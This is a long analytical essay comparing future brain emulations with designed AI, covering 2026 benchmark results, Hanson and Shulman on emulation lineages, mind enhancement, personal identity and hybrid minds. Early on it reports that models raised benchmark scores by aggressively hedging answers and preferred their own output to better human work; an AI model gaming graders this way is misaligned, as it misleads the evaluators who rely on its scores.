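In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Human graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which could make it harder to make AI reliable at complex jobs by having it check itself.

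Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores roughly the same. Two models can therefore do about equally well on benchmark questions and still differ by 17 points on an organisation's actual work. Integration may be one of the things the index doesn't measure.

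The test is small, though, and covers one unusual employer. Removing tasks that AI can do also keeps the average low. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. The remaining items may be much harder, but a human advantage that shrinks this fast is a poor basis for a long-run forecast.

### Other evidence on messy work

Other tests of the same generation of AI give very different results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, done in ordinary office software. The best model scores 75.5%. Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of testing, but it has disclosed a flaw in the test. In July, Mercor (2026) discovered that models were raising their scores by aggressively hedging their answers, and in September it revised the test so that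 noncommittal answers no longer earned credit.

AI scores much lower on harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI on high-value work in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

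These results show that AI can't yet do everything the best people can. They are weaker evidence about how a typical emulation would compare, because most human researchers given the same assignment wouldn't match a particular published discovery either. The harder tests would be more relevant if most workers in an emulation era were copies of a few exceptional people, since those are the people who make such discoveries.

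The remaining human advantage is also becoming difficult to observe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the newest Claude model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind, but these gaps are harder to describe because simple errors no longer explain them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports a similar difficulty in measuring the abilities that matter for AI research.

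### How long integration could protect emulations

Hanson expects integration to stay hard, which fits his general view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he described intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. He said he might change his mind if he saw examples of single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance.

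Large language models look like such an example. Developers trained one network on language, programming and mathematics, rather than building a separate tool for each and joining them, and training formed the connections. Hanson's observation that software reflects the structure of the organisation that wrote it applies less when no organisation wrote the parts separately. Epoch's results show that training hasn't yet produced human-level integration, but they give no sign that more training couldn't produce it.

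The first emulations will also compete with more advanced AI than that of 2026. In the most likely starting situation, designed AI can do most paid work at least as well as people before any emulation exists, which means it has already overcome the integration problem for most work. Emulations could still look for jobs among the most tangled tasks, but they would compete with biological humans, who don't have to rent chips.

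Integration would protect emulations best if AI stalled near its present level or governments kept it there. AI that meets 82% of an employer's requirements still needs someone to find and fix what it misses, and an emulation on affordable hardware could do that job.

### What an emulation era would leave behind

Hanson also makes the weaker claim, in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, that even if designed AI eventually takes all the work, it would contain more human structure if emulations had come first.

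In Hanson's Microsoft example, the older engineer wanted the company's frameworks to last. A young engineer had the opposite interest, since she could move to a new framework and shape it from the start. Someone who only wanted good software would want the company to replace old frameworks neither too early nor too late. Hanson thinks people who want the future to resemble them are in the older engineer's position, with the human mind as their framework.

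An emulation era would keep that framework in use longer, and AI developers would borrow parts of emulated brains because those parts already suited the economy. Without such an era, by the time anyone understood brains well enough to borrow from them, people might have invested too much in other designs to do so.

Hanson bases this on a general view of how anyone influences the distant future. He thinks most attempts fade, and that the method that worked for billions of years was to fill the world with more creatures like oneself, because everything else then adjusts to them.

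The reader who asked what mark horses had left on transport was questioning whether this adjustment would last once its cause was gone. Early cars looked like carriages, and engineers still rate engines in horsepower, but nobody designs motorways for horses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to emulations because, unlike horses, they would design their own successors.

Language models are a bigger problem for Hanson's claim. He assumed that AI developers could copy only what they understood about human minds. Training on text let them copy much without understanding it, including languages, concepts, and ideas about law and morality. An emulation era would therefore mainly add what text conveys poorly, such as how a brain organises memory, attention and emotion. People who care most about passing on human culture would gain little from that, while those who want future minds to work or feel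 as ours do might gain a lot.

Emulated minds would gain more the longer their era lasted. If the economy doubled only about three times before designed AI caught up, rather than the ten times in Hanson's main case, institutions and AI designs would have much less time to develop around emulated minds. A moratorium that held would give them more time.

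## How far an emulated brain can be improved before it becomes something else

Engineers could change an emulated brain after it is scanned, and the emulation could also change itself. The comparisons so far have left out such changes. At top speed and today's rents, an emulation costs about 250 times as much per hour of work as equally skilled designed AI. Improvements could close some of that gap, but they might also turn the person who was scanned into someone or something else.

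### Gains that leave the brain alone

Of the ways to improve an emulated brain, running it faster changes the mind least. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a 10% advantage in speed gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. Engineers don't need to understand the brain to speed it up, as long as they have faster hardware. But much of the recent growth in computing power has come from adding processors that work in parallel, which speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. If that part is a share *f* of the program, *n* processors make the whole program 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n) times as fast. When *f* is 90%, ten processors make it about 5.3 times as fast, and even a million make it less than ten times as fast.

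Running an emulated mind faster does it little direct harm, but brings forward the inflexibility that Hanson expects after a subjective century or two. Two subjective centuries take forty calendar years at five times human speed and about ten weeks at 1,000 times.

Choosing whom to copy requires no neuroscience either, only a reliable measure of good work. If output in some profession has a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the best person in a thousand produces about twice the average, and the best in a billion about 2.8 times. Employers get this gain only once, because they can't pick anyone better than the best person available. Selection changes the makeup of the population without changing any individual. Hanson expects the few people whose copies dominate to be unusually hard-working, conscientious and religious.

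Employers could also select among copies of the same person. They might train a thousand copies of one lawyer by widely different methods, keep the one that learned most, and fill every vacancy with nearly identical copies of it.

Employers could then keep the trained copy from getting tired. Alexander quotes Hanson's figures that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover about 1% per minute of rest. At that rate, a worker who never paused would be down 6% after an hour and nearly 40% after eight. An employer could avoid this by saving the emulated worker's state after a good night's sleep, starting a copy from it for each job, and deleting the copy when the job is done. Alexander's example is a surgeon whose operations are unrelated, so that one night's sleep would be enough for all of them.

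Most of the saving comes from not running emulations during sleep and leisure. An emulation that works 12 hours in every 24 needs twice as much computing per hour of work as a copy that only works. Hanson puts the total saving at a factor of two or three. But deleting a copy also deletes what it learned. For jobs that need preparation, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving a new snapshot after the worker has read the relevant material, then starting copies from that snapshot.

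Improvements by a factor of 2 from selection and 2.5 from resetting would reduce the 250-fold gap to 50-fold. Designed AI doesn't need resetting because it doesn't tire.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Resetting works only with people who accept deletion, and Shulman argues that competition would produce such people. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

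On this argument, a lineage that deletes copies freely can experiment by teaching thousands or millions of them in different ways, then make the best one the template for the next generation and reuse the hardware. Each experiment can build on the last, whereas resetting copies multiplies output only once. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest advantage lets such a lineage outbid its rivals, and emulations that insist on living longer can't afford to run. A loyal lineage could also keep the profits from its discoveries, because its members wouldn't sell pirated copies of themselves.

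Shulman thinks suitable people already exist. Some believe psychological similarity is what matters in survival, so they would regard the loss of a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others would die for a cause, perhaps more readily if another copy could take over their projects. Even someone who cared only about their own future would have reason to make their copies loyal. If A is about to be succeeded by B and C and cares equally about both, A gets the best result when B and C care equally about each other.

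Resetting would also limit *value drift*, the gradual change in what a mind or lineage cares about. The owners of a saved version could test it in staged situations until they knew its loyalties well. Every new copy would start with the same loyalties and end before experience changed them. The lineage's values would change only when somebody chose a new template. Shulman expects this reliability to make superorganisms good at staffing armies and police forces, and perhaps at forming a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

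Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He doubts that a mind stores its values separately, like a small file that every copy could share. As copies adapt to different tasks, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. A lineage that keeps returning to one template avoids that work but innovates less. A copy that has adapted to tax law may be impossible to merge with one that has adapted to shipping. Hanson adds that evolution has already fitted people for loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thinks ordinary contracts would bring most of the same gains. For example, a person could agree before being copied that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

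Hanson's point about merging raises a serious problem for any lineage in a changing economy, because the lineage has to choose new templates often and its values could drift each time. He concedes that contracts would still favour people who accept such terms peacefully, though he expects a weaker effect than Shulman does. On both accounts, the successful lineages would descend from people who were comfortable making and ending short-lived copies of themselves.

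### Changing the brain itself

Sotala groups the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He says a digital mind could improve itself by changing its motivation, improving its algorithms, or designing new mental modules. An emulation could attempt all three, but it would be working on a brain that wasn't designed to be modified.

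*Drug-like adjustment* is the mildest change. Engineers would alter the simulated chemistry to imitate a drug, a gene variant or minor surgery, perhaps to remove boredom and fatigue. They would need to know which receptors to adjust but not how the brain produces thought. Such changes are risky because motivation affects everything else a person does. Sotala warns of *wireheading*, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An upload distressed by its friends' deaths might give itself the delusion that they were alive, and then no longer want to correct it.

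Brain electrodes can leave patients feeling unlike themselves even when the treatment works. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, discusses patients who received them for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some acquired new dispositions and wondered whether these came from themselves or the device. Brennan suggests that people who seek enhancement would take this better, since they want their minds to change. That might make the experience less disturbing, but it doesn't show that the person has changed less.

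*Pruning* could go beyond deleting weak synapses, which the cost estimate already assumes, to removing whole circuits that a job doesn't use. Removing half the remaining synapses would roughly halve the hardware needed. Engineers would have to know what each circuit contributes, which may not be obvious. For example, a negotiator may depend on embarrassment or affection to judge how far to push. Stroke patients often keep most of their abilities after losing a small area of the brain, so some pruning would probably be safe. But brains evolved to withstand injury and ageing, and they may be much less robust to changes that never occur in nature.

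Adding neurons might raise ability, because a skull would no longer limit the brain's size. Sotala cites studies that found brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online essay, long-range connections may matter more than the number of neurons. The fibres that carry fast signals over long distances fill about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's. An emulation could add such connections without needing physical room for them. Still, 20% more synapses would need about 20% more chips, and the new tissue would have to learn before it was useful. Surgeons have transplanted neurons only on a small scale, to treat brain damage, so there is little evidence about whether a large addition would help or disrupt the existing circuits.

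Engineers could improve an emulation by *evolutionary search* without a theory of the brain. They would make random changes to many copies, test them, keep the best and repeat. Suppose one change in a thousand raises output by 1%, and each round tests a thousand variants. Seventy rounds would roughly double output. If each test lasted a 40-hour week, a round would cost $440 million at $11,000 per subjective hour, and the whole search $31 billion. If engineers had already distilled the emulation into a network that ran for $22 an hour, the search would cost $62 million.

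At five times human speed, the search would take 23 days. But a week-long test would miss slow changes, such as a parent's loss of interest in their children. If each test lasted a subjective year, the same search would take fourteen calendar years. A developer in a hurry would choose the short test, and the search would then preserve only what that test measured. Shulman also expects most alterations to leave a copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill. A lineage that improved itself this way would need people willing to create and delete thousands of damaged versions of themselves.

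*Rewriting* replaces the brain's methods with better ones. Sotala illustrates how large such gains can be in ordinary software with a production-planning problem on which performance improved 43 million times between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Nobody knows whether the brain has room for similar gains. He also describes a proposal for a "codic cortex", a brain region that would perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. To rewrite a brain, engineers would need a good theory of how it works, and anyone with such a theory could also build a mind without starting from a person.

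### How high the ceiling is

Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that engineers will find only "a limited set of tweaks", because they will still understand the brain poorly. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), he compares brains to dozens of old financial programs for which you have only the tangled machine code, not the source code. You could copy and run the programs, but you would struggle to extract a general design from them. He also thinks that brains age like legacy software, and that programmers have had little success in making old software flexible again.

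A limited set of tweaks could still raise output a great deal. Hanson uses a thousand useful tweaks as a milestone in his scenario. If each raised output by 0.1% and their effects multiplied, output would rise 2.7-fold. If each raised it by 1%, output would rise about 21,000-fold. Real tweaks would often interfere with one another, so the second figure is an upper limit.

Evolution gives another reason to expect small gains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes *Algernon's law*, which holds that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably has no net benefit for survival and reproduction. A simple change that raised intelligence would therefore tend to have a hidden drawback. Drugs and genes show how such drawbacks might arise. Antidepressants alter emotional responses as well as mood, benzodiazepines calm people but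 make it harder to form new memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An engineer who adjusted a receptor to improve concentration would probably change other things too.

In the mailing-list exchange, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that emulated brains could be improved much further. He said that brains differ from one another far less than programs do, and that whole sciences exist to describe them. He also thought that a fairly small number of principles organise the brain as it grows and learns, so engineers would need to understand only those. As evidence of modularity, he pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson replied that this one result doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software, and that nobody knows whether the principles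 are few.

Experiments on emulations could settle much of this disagreement. Engineers could make any neuron fire, set the number of receptors on any cell, and undo every change. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, suggests that a single set of commands could run billions of such experiments. Algernon's law also has exceptions, because brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on scarce food, and evolution selected for reproduction rather than for skill at work such as drafting contracts.

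Emulated brains can probably be improved further than Hanson assumed. In the most likely starting situation, very capable designed AI will already have helped to work out how neurons change, so the first emulations will be much better documented than he expected. But being easier to improve may not help emulations last. According to the same discussion, if brains are easy to alter, employers will alter them as soon as they can, because they want workers that focus on the task and raise no ethical objections, and an economy of faithful emulations would then hardly exist.

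### What makes a changed mind the same person

Derek Parfit argued that surviving a change doesn't require strict identity, only a relation that can hold between one person and several copies. Shulman quotes Parfit's definitions. Two stages of a life are psychologically *connected* if direct links join them, such as a memory of an earlier experience. They are *continuous* if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. For example, a woman of eighty may remember almost nothing from when she was eight, but she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being thirty.

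To examine whether a person could survive gradual uploading, Chalmers imagines a surgeon who each month replaces 1% of Dave's brain with a circuit that does exactly the same job. No single month seems to kill Dave, so the wholly artificial person after 100 months seems to be him. One can reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. The argument supports uploading better than it supports enhancement, because Dave's new parts behave just like the old ones. For enhancement, Chalmers requires reasonable psychological continuity between each stage and the next.

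The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement even when a chain of this kind exists. As Brennan explains his position, a moderate enhancement raises an ability to a level within or just beyond what humans can now reach, while a radical one raises it far beyond that. Agar thinks radically enhanced people would find their earlier experiences and achievements boring, forget them more easily, and care only about their new future, so the earlier self would effectively be dead.

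Brennan replies that a society could add moderate enhancements over generations until the result would look radical to us. He avoids radical change in any one life by requiring each enhancement to be moderate compared with that individual's baseline, and by making some changes before birth or in early childhood. This wouldn't work for a lineage of adult copies, who all inherit the original's memories and therefore her baseline. It might work for emulated children who grew up with the new abilities, but they would be different people from the original.

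Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, asks whether an enhancement removes an *essential property*, one that a person can't lose without ceasing to exist. If it does, the enhanced mind belongs to someone else, and choosing the enhancement is like suicide. Which properties are essential depends on one's theory of persons. People who think we are our physical matter will say that the upload was never the original person. Those who think there is no self will say that nobody's survival is at stake, but may still want more intelligence in the universe. Supporters of uploading mostly hold what Schneider calls *patternism*, the view that a person is a configuration of memories, senses, attention and reasoning. On that view, a person can survive a move to new hardware but may not survive an enhancement that changes the configuration.

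The table applies these tests to an emulated contract lawyer as she goes through seven changes in order. The columns correspond to Parfit's connectedness, Chalmers's condition, Agar's objection and patternism.

| Change | Direct links to the original | Continuity at each stage | Still cares about her old life | Same overall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She runs five times as fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
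| Her employer trains many copies, keeps the best, and resets it every hour | Yes | Yes, between templates | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers remove her boredom and reduce her anxiety | Most | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| They remove her sense of smell, hunger and sexual desire | Fewer | Yes, if they go slowly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| They add 20% more cortex and train it | Fewer | Yes, if they go slowly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
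| They put her through 300 rounds of evolutionary search | Few | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| They replace her cognitive architecture, one part at a time | Almost none | Possibly | Unlikely | No |

The tests give the same answer at the start but different answers once engineers remove circuits. By the last row, only stepwise continuity could still support the claim that she has survived. The first row also shows a problem with Agar's definition. Thinking five times as fast as any human is a radical enhancement, yet it gives her no obvious reason to find her marriage boring.

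No test of personal identity has general support. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate; 38% thought the traveller survives and 31% thought the traveller dies. Hanson writes that it isn't clear whether the identity of copies fades gradually or breaks at some point as they become more different.

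### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose each change keeps 99% of what mattered about the lawyer. After *n* changes, she has kept 0.99^n of it, which is 37% after 100 changes and 0.7% after 500. Each version is almost the same as the one before, which preserves continuity, but the last version has almost no connectedness to the first.

How much she loses in the end depends on how much each change gains her. Selection and resetting left a fiftyfold gap in cost. If other changes had to close it and their gains multiplied, the results would be:

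| Gain in output per change | Kept per change | Changes needed | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 393 | 2% |
| 5% | 99% | 80 | 45% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 393 | 67% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 393 | 96% |

How far an emulated brain can be improved before it becomes something else depends on how much of the original person is lost for each gain in ability. Engineers who find large improvements, or who make small ones very precisely, can greatly increase a mind's abilities and leave most of the person intact.

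Losses need not compound this way. Changes can overlap, so ten revisions to how the lawyer experiences boredom can't remove more than her original experience of it. Changes in unrelated directions also partly cancel, so a hundred random steps of equal size typically end about ten steps from the start, not a hundred. Most usefully, engineers can compare each new version with the archived original rather than with the previous version. If they rejected every version that kept less than 90% of whatever they measured, they could never lose more than 10% of it.

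People also change over an ordinary lifetime. Someone who keeps 99% of what matters to them each year will keep 55% of it from age twenty to eighty, yet we don't usually conclude that they have become a different person.

The simple formula can also be too optimistic. If an early change weakens the lawyer's wish to remain herself, she will approve later changes she would once have refused, and the losses will accelerate. Errors may also affect values more than other traits. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that the structures beneath the cortex are especially important to what people value. These structures also vary more physically than the cortex does, so they will be harder to model accurately. An emulation could therefore reason well while caring about the wrong things, and tests of work performance might not reveal it.

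### Keeping up with designed AI

Developers can improve designed AI with fewer constraints than an emulated brain, because the next model has to be capable and behave acceptably but doesn't have to be the same individual as the last one. They can enlarge a network, change its architecture, train it on different data, or discard it and start again. Sotala expected designed AI to have an advantage because engineers could build it to be easy to understand and modify. Large trained networks turned out to be hard to understand, but developers still improve them quickly.

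Emulation developers have to meet that extra requirement, and the testing takes time. In the earlier example, one carefully tested doubling of output took fourteen years. By comparison, the best AI score on Epoch's test of real work rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.

Suppose designed AI doubled its output per chip every year. To keep the gap from widening, the lawyer's lineage would need seventy 1% improvements a year. If each improvement preserved 99% of what mattered, the lineage would lose half of it every year and have less than 0.1% left after ten years. If each preserved 99.99%, the lineage would still have 93% after ten years. It could therefore stay both competitive and human only if its engineers were extremely precise, but that precision requires long tests, which make the lineage fall behind.

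The lineage could also stop changing and accept a lower income. Shulman doubts that this would remain possible under unrestrained competition. If a change raises both productivity and the risk of insanity or altered values, the lineages that adopt it can expand enormously, and those that refuse may no longer earn enough to keep running. Refusing is much easier for an emulation that can pay for its hardware without working.

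## Minds that combine an emulated brain with designed modules

An emulation that can't improve its own brain fast enough could get the missing abilities from AI developers. The resulting hybrid might do far more work per dollar than an emulation alone. But only its human part, or *core*, would continue the life of the scanned person, and the core might eventually produce less than it costs to run.

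### Tools, implants and replacements

The simplest hybrid leaves the emulated brain unchanged and lets it use tools through a simulated body. An emulated lawyer could sit in a simulated office, read an AI's draft on a screen and type her corrections. Her reading and typing speed would then limit the work. If the AI writes a 20,000-word contract in one minute, and she reads 250 words per subjective minute while running at five times human speed, she needs 16 minutes of calendar time to read it.

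Engineers could avoid this delay by wiring the software into her simulated neurons. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) call this kind of extension to a biological brain an *exocortex*. They expected people to have exocortices before anyone could upload, and thought an exocortex might become the way to upload. As the biological brain aged, the exocortex would take over its functions until the person existed only in the exocortex.

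Designed modules are hard to connect to a biological brain. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200–250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola guess that a module would need at least millions of connections to become part of the mind. A brain implant they cite had 96 electrodes. In an emulation, engineers could add a million connections by editing the model.

The brain would still have to learn what the new signals mean. Sotala and Valpola think it could, because the whole cortex seems to use variations of one learning method. When experimenters rerouted signals from a young animal's eyes to the region that normally handles sound, that region learned to represent images. Adults who receive visual information as a pattern of touch on the tongue feel a tickle at first and later something like sight.

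This learning would take at least days, and more likely months or years. At today's chip rental prices, a subjective year of training would cost an emulation $96 million and take ten weeks of real time. Every later copy would start with the module already integrated, so employers of a popular worker could spread the cost over millions of hours of work.

The most drastic option is to replace a brain region with a designed module. A distilled copy of the region would do the same job with less computation, while a designed module might use a better method. Chalmers thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed of nonbiological systems. An emulated core that runs more slowly than its modules has the same problem.

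### Joining several brains

Engineers could also connect brains to one another. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist whose brain is joined to a physicist's. A phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only somebody with deep knowledge of both would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to suspect that this was worth the time. A joined mind could notice the resemblance at once. Joining might also stop group members from leaving the work to others, since each member would have the same aims as the group.

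Cutting the fibres between the halves of the brain, as surgeons have done to treat epilepsy, can leave two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. This suggests that connecting two whole brains would produce one mind that attends to one thing at a time. To keep several trains of thought going, the connected brains would need an exocortex that held their shared memories and kept the separate processes from interfering with each other.

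Joined minds would share knowledge better than separate emulations do, but each brain would still need as much hardware. Two brains need about 40,000 chips, so joining an economist and a physicist would be worthwhile only if they achieved more together than they would separately. Designed AI can get much the same benefit without a merger, because developers can train one network in both fields.

Merging minds could also go wrong in ways that ordinary teamwork doesn't. Two minds might merge because both want to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. A competitor might build a flawed mind and offer it as a partner. Courts would have to decide whether the merged mind is responsible for its members' debts. Hanson doubts that copies of the same mind could merge again after training for different trades, and there is even more reason to doubt that people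 who were never alike could merge.

If emulations earned more by joining their minds together, those that don't care about keeping a separate identity could afford more copies and would spread. Sotala and Valpola compare the possible result to bacteria, which exchange genes freely. Groups might eventually share almost all their memories and differ only in their goals. Such a group would descend entirely from humans but would not be a faithful copy of any one person.

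### Moravec's upload among the AIs

Hybrids that buy their modules from AI developers might not remain human-derived in any useful sense. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Uploads and AI programs share this network and trade their work for memory and computing time. Those that get too little of either shrink, disappear or merge with others, as companies do.

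Moravec thought a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body, because people in sensory deprivation tanks start to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Each upload therefore starts at a disadvantage, because it has to use a lot of computing power to simulate a body and surroundings. It also has to turn everything it deals with into something a body could see or touch, so that another program appears as an animal, a file as a book and an accounting entry as a coin. Its brain then does more work to turn these pictures back into abstractions.

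AI programs avoid both kinds of overhead. Moravec gave the example of a chess program, which works on a compact description of the position and doesn't model the wooden pieces. He compared an upload in this economy to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

A few uploads might earn a living by making human-flavoured art. The others have a strong incentive to economise:

1. They delete the simulated body and the parts of the brain that interpret its senses. Simpler programs give them roughly the same experience, but only in the details they would notice.
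2. They are still slower than the AIs, so they replace some of their innermost mental processes with programs bought from them.
3. They continue piece by piece until their thinking has lost every trace of a body. Moravec thought the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, but that nobody could still call it human.

Uploads choose to replace parts of their emulated brains with designed modules, and each replacement saves them money. Although each purchase is sensible, together they lead the uploads to lose their humanity.

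Moravec's figures probably overstate the early savings. He estimated that a brain takes up less than 10^15 bits, and assumed that its simulated body and surroundings might take a thousand times more, in which case deleting them would free 99.9% of the storage. But by current estimates the brain needs about 20,000 chips, while a single graphics chip can draw a convincing room, so most of the saving would come from deleting brain regions. Deleting a third of the synapses would cut the cost of an emulation at its top speed from $11,000 to about $7,300 per subjective hour. Equally skilled designed AI would still cost $44, so the pressure to replace the rest of the brain would hardly ease.

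### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a similar decline in which many of the replacement parts come from other uploads. In this scenario, researchers learn to isolate single abilities in uploaded brains and connect them to parts of other brains. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. Some modules specialise in translating between standards.

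Uploads then begin to rent modules instead of keeping their own abilities. An upload that can rent an excellent arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic. It can also rent a language module to express its thoughts, and even an executive module to scan its goals and manage its assets. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that rent.

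Bostrom thought this could end in a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody in it. His argument starts from things we already treat as having no experiences of their own:

- *Large organisations.* A company can be more complex than any of its staff, but few people think it feels pleasure or pain beyond what its members feel.
- *Small components.* A surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain doesn't harm that part, and a programmer who erases some code doesn't harm the code.

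Today, whole people exist at a level between single modules and vast colonies of modules. If competition favoured only those two levels, with nothing like a whole mind in between, there might be no one left whose life could go well or badly.

This conclusion holds only if neither the modules nor the colonies are conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. The theory of attention that Sotala and Valpola use gives some reason to worry that the colonies wouldn't be. On that theory, regions of the cortex constantly influence one another's activity until most of them represent the same thing, which produces a single focus of attention. Modules that only exchanged finished answers wouldn't influence one another in this way. But Sotala and Valpola don't say why attention should come with experience, so a colony without a single focus of attention might still be conscious.

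Bostrom considered whether consciousness might survive as a signal, just as a peacock's tail survives because it signals good health. He doubted it, because auditors could inspect a mind's software directly with far fewer resources.

He also considered why outsourcing might stop early. A mathematics module may have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to the executive that uses them. If so, standard parts would work badly together, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom found no strong reason to expect this. Human minds evolved under the limits of biological neurons, and the best design could be very different once engineers can copy modules at will and send far more data between them. Even if the most efficient bundle were about the size of a human mind, it wouldn't have to be designed like one.

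### Why Hanson expects the core to last

Hanson is more optimistic because he thinks the central parts of the brain would be the hardest to replace. On Overcoming Bias, he calls two brain networks the most tangled. One manages attention, working memory and decisions. The other handles mind-wandering, self-reflection and the retrieval of long-term memories. He suggests that descendants of human minds might keep both networks and connect new modules to them.

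On this view, the two networks resemble the banks' old COBOL programs and become harder to replace with each module attached to them. Moravec's uploads would therefore stop at his second step.

All three authors expect uploads to replace their peripheral abilities first, so seeing this happen can't show which of them is right about the core. Hanson's prediction holds only if the two networks add enough value to justify their cost, which rises as the modules around them improve.

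### The bottleneck

The formula that gives the benefit of adding processors to a partly parallel program also applies to hybrids. Engineers call it *Amdahl's law*, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If the core has to do a share *h* of the work, and modules do the rest *k* times as fast as the core could, the whole mind speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k).

Suppose a job would take an emulated brain 100 hours alone. In a hybrid mind, the brain still has to do 10% of the work itself, while designed modules do the rest 1,000 times faster. The brain's share takes ten hours and the modules' share takes 5.4 minutes, for a total of 10.09 hours. The hybrid is therefore only about 9.9 times as fast as the brain alone, and even infinitely fast modules would make it only ten times as fast.

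The table below varies the core's share. Its costs are based on $11,000 per subjective hour of the core and $44 per hour of human work that the modules replace, on the assumption that the core's chips can do something else while the modules work.

| Core's share of the work | Speed-up of the whole mind | How much faster a mind with no core would be | Cost per hour of equivalent work |
|---|---|---|---|
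| 50% | 2 times | 500 times | $5,522 |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 101 times | $1,140 |
| 1% | 91 times | 11 times | $154 |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 2 times | $55 |
| None | 1,000 times | – | $44 |

A hybrid with a 10% core costs much less than an emulation without modules but 26 times as much as designed AI, and the core accounts for about 97% of the hybrid's cost. Making the modules another thousand times faster would speed up the whole mind by less than 1%, whereas cutting the core's share from 10% to 5% would almost double its speed. Anyone trying to improve the hybrid would therefore work on replacing more of the core.

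Copying the core doesn't remove the bottleneck. Ten copies can do ten jobs at once, but each job still takes as long and costs as much as before. A faster core would help. If distillation also brought the core's cost down to $22 an hour, money would no longer be a reason to drop it, though it might still delay urgent work.

The core's share isn't fixed, however, because people can use better tools to attempt larger projects. An emulation that spends ten hours making decisions might direct 10,000 hours of module work instead of 90, as the head of a large firm directs more work than a shopkeeper. Its share would then be 0.1%, and it would add only 25% to the cost. A human core is therefore affordable in jobs where a few decisions direct a lot of other work. Its owners would keep it only if its decisions were enough better than a module's to justify the extra cost and delay.

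### What happened in chess

Computer-assisted chess is the longest-running experiment with human-machine teams. In an article for the New York Review of Books, the former world champion Garry Kasparov recalls a 1998 match in Spain in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a chess program of their choice during play. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Computer assistance had cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation. Emulations selected for a rare talent could lose their advantage in the same way once everyone could buy a module for it.

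In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two amateurs with three computers won the tournament. They were better than the grandmasters at directing their machines. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than either a strong player or a strong computer.

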